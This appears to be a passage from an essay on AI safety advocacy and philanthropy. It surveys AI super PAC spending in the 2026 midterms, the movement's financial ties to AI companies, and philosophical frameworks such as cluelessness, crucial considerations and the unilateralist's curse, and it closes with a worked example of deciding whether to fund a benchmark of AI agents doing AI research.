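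Even so, safety advocates probably made only a modest difference to the later campaign against regulation. Several of Trump's advisers reject the idea that AGI is close. Sacks thinks America wins if the world runs on American technology, and he didn't need Amodei's argument to reach that view. Safety advocates helped make the race with China respectable among Biden administration officials, but companies had an obvious interest in mentioning China whether or not anyone else did.

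The story may also be partly wrong. Transformer reports that China's most detailed AI plan doesn't mention AGI and is mostly about using AI throughout the economy, although the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. One participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that Washington's talk of a race for global dominance made it harder for people in China to argue for guardrails. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so it had some reason to go easier on that funder's part in the story.

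### What did the midterms show?

The super PAC Leading the Future began with more than $100 million and seemed likely to frighten politicians away from regulating AI, but by October it had reported a quarter with no new donations. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November. Groups that oppose strict regulation spent $27.9 million, while safety groups and populist critics of the industry spent $44.4 million.

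Two of the populist groups campaigned against 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest bet of the general election. Public First, a pro-safety group, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation.

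That probably gives campaign money too much credit. Democrats won almost everywhere, so most groups that opposed vulnerable Republicans would have done well. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judges that AI didn't decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but that question combines fear of AI with anger about nearby data centres. The results do show that supporting regulation wasn't the handicap Leading the Future had hoped to make it. The September campaign doesn't seem to have reassured the public either. In a Politico poll published around then, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

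### Would it be better to campaign openly?

An open campaign for a pause in AI development has no other purpose for a journalist to uncover, and it can change the debate quickly. Johnston cites polling suggesting that AI became more important to the public in the week after Coxon's resignation than in the whole year before. But openness didn't protect Coxon or the signatories of the July letter from accusations of a hidden plan.

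Open campaigns about extinction have also struggled to attract people. PauseAI, the largest international group of this kind, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares this with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town at about the same time, which got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. In November, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. The paper also describes an experiment in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about extinction did the least to make them willing to act.

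A safety advocate might join the protests over data centres because fewer data centres would mean less compute. A neighbour who worries about electricity bills could then feel as misled as the congressman who wanted to stop smuggling. Advocates can avoid this by leading with the shared concern while being open about their wish to limit compute. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how parts of the American right came to AI safety through harm to children from chatbots. Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, have signed the same public statement on AI without having to pretend they agree on anything else.

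Quiet work is still better suited than rallies to some tasks, such as designing a tamper-resistant chip or drafting the definition of a reportable incident. The large spending bills that carry chip rules also get little public attention. But people doing quiet work can be open about its purpose. Longview's public call for chip research lists a possible agreement with China as one of its goals, so nobody can later reveal that goal as a secret.

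### Is the movement too close to AI companies?

Other critics worry that effective altruists are too friendly with the AI industry to restrain it. Williams (2026) argues this in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, and adds that the movement's members are too willing to let AI take over from people. Trump's allies cite some of the same connections, such as those with Anthropic, but they think the movement is using the industry to get regulation.

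Both sets of critics can cite campaign money as evidence. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors, including money from Anthropic, OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz. Wang says Anthropic is the main funder of Public First. The midterms were therefore partly a fight between AI companies, one of which wants rules that it may find easier to follow than its competitors would.

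The movement's future income also depends on the industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that as much as $40 billion a year in new funding depends on two companies' stock-market listings. If donors hold their wealth in AI shares, a law that slowed the companies would also shrink the budget for safety work. Grantees can still scrutinize AI companies. Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, investigated OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack. But investigating an accident threatens a donor's fortune much less than campaigning to stop frontier development would. Donors also generally don't have to disclose which AI shares they own.

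## How should a funder choose when an effect could go either way?

There are good reasons to think that verification features in AI chips might lead to a treaty, and also that they might push other countries to build chips without them. More research may eventually show which effect is larger, but often not before a funder has to decide. Philosophers use the term *cluelessness* for a more general version of this problem, which is how to choose actions by their consequences when we can't foresee most of them.

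### Effects that nobody can foresee

James Lenman published the best-known version of the argument in 2000, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) lays out its steps. Many acts influence who will be born, and so do the trivial acts that lead to them. The people who are born then affect the world for centuries, so anyone deciding what to do can foresee only a tiny part of the result. *Consequentialism* holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences. If it is true, people can hardly ever know whether an important act was right, and they could not know even that Hitler was wrong to start the Holocaust. Lenman rejects consequentialism because we plainly do know this.

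Non-consequentialists face this problem too. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. She also rejects the idea that distant effects fade away or cancel out. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which child a couple conceives. If an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, their total will be about 80 units from zero on average, and more effects would increase that distance.

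Greaves argues that people should choose by *expected value*, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might walking past her. Each such possibility has an equally likely counterpart under the other choice, so the two cancel out when we compare expected values, even though the actual effects won't.

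This relies on the principle that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no more reason to expect one than another. That principle can contradict itself. Someone who knows nothing about a book's cover could give red a probability of one half (red or not red) or one tenth (one of ten colours). Greaves concludes that the principle needs limits, though she can't yet say what they are. Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), argues that nobody can defend it independently, but that all practical reasoning would collapse without it. An AI safety funder can therefore reasonably ignore the chance that a grant will make somebody miss a train and change who is born.

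### Known reasons that pull in opposite directions

*Complex cluelessness*, as Greaves calls it, is harder to dismiss. It arises when people have some reasons to expect one option's wider effects to be better, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh those reasons against each other.

Her example is a charity that gives out malaria bednets. Evaluators recommend it because it saves young children's lives. But saving children also changes population size, and people disagree about whether a larger population is good. Foreign money may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. These arguments have no exact opposites to cancel them out. Having inconclusive arguments on both sides also doesn't justify treating the odds as even.

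Most disputes about upstream work in AI safety involve actions with opposing effects. For example, chip export controls slow Chinese developers down but also give Chinese chipmakers more customers. These effects have different causes and sizes, so they need not cancel out.

One way to represent such doubt is with a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. In the earlier arithmetic for a chip feature, the grant helped only if a rival's own chips would lower the chance of a treaty by less than 20 percentage points. If the evidence allows anything from 10 to 40 points, the grant could raise the chance of a treaty by half a point or lower it by a full point. Greaves considers three rules for choosing in this position:

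| Rule | Result for the grant |
|---|---|
| An option is acceptable unless another is better across the whole range | The funder may pay or refuse |
| An option is unacceptable if another is better anywhere in the range | Both paying and refusing are wrong |
| An option's status is settled only if every figure in the range gives the same verdict | There is no definite answer |

She thinks the third is the best explanation of why these choices feel so uncomfortable, but it doesn't help anybody make them. A sceptic would tell the funder to act on a best guess, and in practice funders have to do something like that. But a guess of 19 points instead of 21 is a poor reason to spend millions. The range is more useful for deciding which number to investigate.

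Greaves also notes that choosing a job or a degree has the same structure, and most people manage without being paralysed. Burch-Brown argues in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) that some patterns of action tend to turn out better than others, so people can follow general strategies. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves can't separate the easy cases from the hard ones. Burch-Brown's approach works best where people can compare many past attempts, which a charity can do for bednets but no one can do for AI treaties.

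### Facts that would reverse a plan

Sometimes a single fact or argument matters more than all the careful weighing because it calls for a major change of direction. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, calls this a *crucial consideration*. He gives the example of a hiker who is fine-tuning a route and working out how much water to carry, then discovers that the magnet in the compass has come loose.

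A series of considerations can reverse a decision repeatedly. Bostrom gives the example of somebody who plans to vote, then realises that one vote almost never changes the result, then that an election affects millions of people, so even a tiny chance of changing it is worth the trip. But if the election is close, either about half of the voters must be choosing the wrong candidate or the candidates must be about equally good. This voter may be a better judge than most, but most people think that about themselves. Bostrom continues for several more steps and sees no reason to believe he has reached the last one.

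Bostrom thinks this happens less in ordinary life because billions of people have tried to live well and have learned from the results. Nobody has comparable experience of steering the arrival of superintelligence. A chess program has a similar problem. It can't calculate every game to the end, so it looks several moves ahead and scores the position by simple features, such as the number of pieces left. For humanity's long-term future, Bostrom suggests scoring actions by how much they raise the probability of an "OK outcome", one without an existential catastrophe. He presents this only as a rule of thumb. A funder can use it to choose a goal, but not to tell whether a particular grant will help.

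A funder can still ask which single fact would reverse the decision and whether anyone could find it out cheaply. For the brain emulation grant in Bostrom's book, that fact was whether the research would produce neuromorphic AI before it produced a working emulation. Asking neuroscientists and AI developers about this for a few months would have helped more than a better estimate of how long emulation would take.

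### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Nobody can investigate a possibility that no one has thought of. In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni argued that being unaware of possibilities, or *unawareness*, is worse than ordinary uncertainty. A gambler knows every possible roll of the dice, but people who care about the whole future know only some of the possibilities, and those only in outline. For instance, somebody who had never heard that AI might be hard to control could have wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, to protect humanity from other dangers.

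DiGiovanni doesn't think the possibilities people haven't thought of cancel out. People learn something about what else they may be missing each time they discover a new one, but it isn't clear which way that should change their view. He applies this to research on keeping AI under control, which might prevent a disaster but might also make companies complacent or speed up AI. Even success would be hard to value, because nobody knows what people would do with the future it saved. He concludes that concern for everyone who will ever live gives no reason to prefer AI safety work to anything else. Other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion, would remain.

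Some critics say the conclusion makes no practical difference, because if the argument is right, no alternative is better either, so people may as well carry on. DiGiovanni can reply that the argument also removes their original reason for carrying on. Others doubt that a clear line separates ordinary decisions, where people understand enough to trust their best guess, from those where they don't.

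The argument is strongest against claims about what will happen in millions of years. Many AI safety funders mainly want to stop people alive today from being killed, and they can study some of what that depends on, such as whether buyers would reject a chip with a tracking feature. DiGiovanni thinks even the arrival of superintelligence is too unfamiliar to study this way, but that seems too pessimistic about effects that might appear within a year or two of a grant.

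### How far should a funder follow a long argument?

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, has argued that people shouldn't base big decisions on detailed, abstract arguments about the far future. He prefers to combine several rough lines of evidence and limit how much any one of them can count, no matter how large the stakes it implies.

If an argument has five steps and each has an 80% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 33% chance. Suppose a grant does 10 units of good if the argument holds. If the grant does nothing when the argument fails, its expected value is still positive. But if it can do harm when the argument fails, it is worth making only if that harm averages less than about 4.9 units. With two steps, the limit would be nearly 18. So the longer the argument, the surer a funder needs to be that failure would do little harm.

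Short arguments can mislead too. "More safety research makes AI safer" has only one step, but it leaves out how a company might respond. Despite Karnofsky's preference, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in the hope of influencing it, which required a fairly long chain of events to go well.

The main reply to Karnofsky is that refusing a grant is also a choice with unknown effects. A rejected team may join an AI company, or a less careful funder may pay for the project. Saving the money for later can also do harm if others copy the decision and everyone misses an opportunity that won't come again. Unknown effects therefore don't automatically favour doing nothing. However, a funder can usually reverse a refusal next year, whereas it can't take back a method its grantee has published.

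### When one yes is enough

A funder is one of several who could act on the same opportunity. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any member of a group can act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefits makes the decision for everybody. Their example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner who imported one or two dozen rabbits for hunting in 1859. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

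Suppose that a project's true value is −1, so it does harm. Several funders judge it independently, and their estimates are correct on average but have a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall within one unit of the truth. Each funder has a 16% chance of thinking that the project is good. If N funders could each pay for it alone, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.84^N.

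| Number of funders | Chance that somebody funds the harmful project |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

None of these funders is selfish or biased. They simply make honest mistakes, and the most optimistic mistake wins.

If all ten funders raised their bar and funded only projects they valued above about 1.1, the chance that somebody funded the harmful one would fall from 82% back to 16%. A project with a true value of +1 would still have a better than 99% chance of finding a funder, because only one of the ten has to value it that highly. If they voted instead, a majority would approve the harmful project about 0.2% of the time and the good one about 99% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues show that even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias towards action, though they don't expect anyone to adopt that rule.

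Giving each funder a veto creates the opposite problem, because the ten funders would block the good project 82% of the time. A funder should therefore ask others for their reasons without treating every objection as decisive.

The calculation assumes that the funders make mistakes independently. AI safety grantmakers read the same forums and often know each other, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were identical, the chance would stay at 16% no matter how many funders there were. Large projects may also have only one possible funder, since Coefficient Giving controls so much of the money.

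Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their warning about the unilateralist's curse. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, but officials with access to them would probably have voted to stop him. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue against them. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* adds that people wrongly assume the curse affects every group, when those who understand their position can allow for it. Both criticisms are fair, but dissidents like Ellsberg faced strong pressure not to act. AI safety grantmakers have fast-growing budgets and are employed to find things to fund, so they probably need the warning more than he did.

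### Rules for deciding anyway

**Steps that can be undone are the better choice.** A mistake then does less harm, though some harm may come before anybody notices it. The effects themselves need to be reversible, and stopping the payments doesn't always reverse them. If a funder closes a training programme, for example, its alumni keep their skills. Steps that are easy to undo are also easy for opponents to undo, as President Trump did with Biden's rule on reporting large training runs. A treaty, by contrast, is useful partly because governments can't easily leave it.

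**A funder can pay in stages, with stopping conditions agreed at the start.** It might fund a chip prototype and stop if no chipmaker will test it within a year. Agreeing on the condition in advance matters because, by the end of that year, the grantmaker will know the team and want it to succeed. But stopping may come too late to undo a grant's effects. If Open Philanthropy had ended its payments to OpenAI early, it still couldn't have taken back its endorsement.

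**A funder should look for side effects before paying.** Suppose a grant would do 10 units of good if companies responded well and 15 units of harm if they responded badly, and both are equally likely. Its expected value is −2.5, so the funder should refuse. But if the funder could predict the response correctly 80% of the time by interviewing people at those companies, it could make the grant only when it predicted a good response. The expected value would then be 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 15 = +2.5, before subtracting the cost of the interviews.

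A funder should ask those who declined a project why they did, because their reasons matter more than their number. Suppose a funder values a project at +0.8 and four others turned it down. If all four studied it and valued it at −0.4, the five estimates average about −0.2. If only one did, and the other three had run out of money, there are just two estimates, which average +0.2.

**A funder can favor steps that help under several theories.** Better security against theft, for example, is useful whether the main danger comes from terrorists, rival states or careless companies. This approach protects a funder who is wrong about which theory is true, but not against an effect that all the theories leave out. It can also mean giving up a project that would do far more good if one theory were right.

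Richard Ngo proposes two more rules in *What just happened?*, his history of how safety researchers helped to speed up AI. One is that people should act as if they were choosing for many others, since others may copy them or reason in the same way. He compares people who argue from their own small extra effect to an investor who agrees that the stock market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. Both assume that others won't make the same calculation. Ngo accepts that the rule is blunt, especially for people in unusual positions. It works best for policies ("we pay for research that developers could train on") rather than individual projects, because it would be absurd for every funder to choose the same project.

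He also wants people to say publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and to admit it later if those beliefs change or prove wrong. He thinks individuals should do this in their own names, because nobody feels responsible for a group statement. For example, he says that if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to push AI capabilities forward, Anthropic's employees and the wider field could have reacted when the company began to do so.

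### One invented grant

A team asks a funder for $2 million to build a set of tasks that measure how well AI agents can do AI research by themselves. The team wants to publish the tasks and every model's scores. Governments would then see when AI begins to speed up its own development, and could set limits in time. But developers could train their models on the tasks, and the scores would show competitors who is ahead. Four other funders have declined. The funder could pay for the public version, ask the team to keep the tasks private, or refuse.

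| Rule | What it favours | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer steps that can be undone | Private tasks, or refusing | Outsiders can't check whether private tasks are any good |
| Fund in stages | $200,000 for a six-month trial | AI may reach the danger point during the trial |
| Look for side effects | Asking developers' engineers whether they would train on the tasks | Asking tells the developers that the tasks could be useful |
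| Consult those who declined | Refusing, if they studied the project and expect harm | They may all have made the same mistake |
| Help under several theories | Private tasks | They do little if the main danger is misuse by terrorists |
| Act as if choosing for many | Private tasks | The team may find publishing better for its careers |
| State what would change the decision | Publishing the funder's conditions | A developer may try to appear to meet them |

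A funder who chooses as if deciding for many funders has a reason to avoid two of the options, paying for a public set of tasks and refusing to fund. If ten funders each paid for a public set, developers could use the tasks to train AI systems to do AI research. If all ten refused, governments would have to rely on what companies chose to tell them.

Private tasks look like the best choice, as long as the funder is open about the project and its purpose. The team could give full results to a few government testers and tell the public only whether any model had passed a level set in advance. This would still warn voters while telling competitors less about who was ahead. The funder could promise to stop if the tasks leaked or if no government agreed to use the results.

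The rules still conflict on the six-month trial. If the funder expects no model to pass the level for several years, waiting for the trial does little harm, and the trial may reveal a serious flaw. If a model could pass the level within the year, the funder should probably skip the trial and pay for the whole private version now, even though it will know less about what could go wrong.
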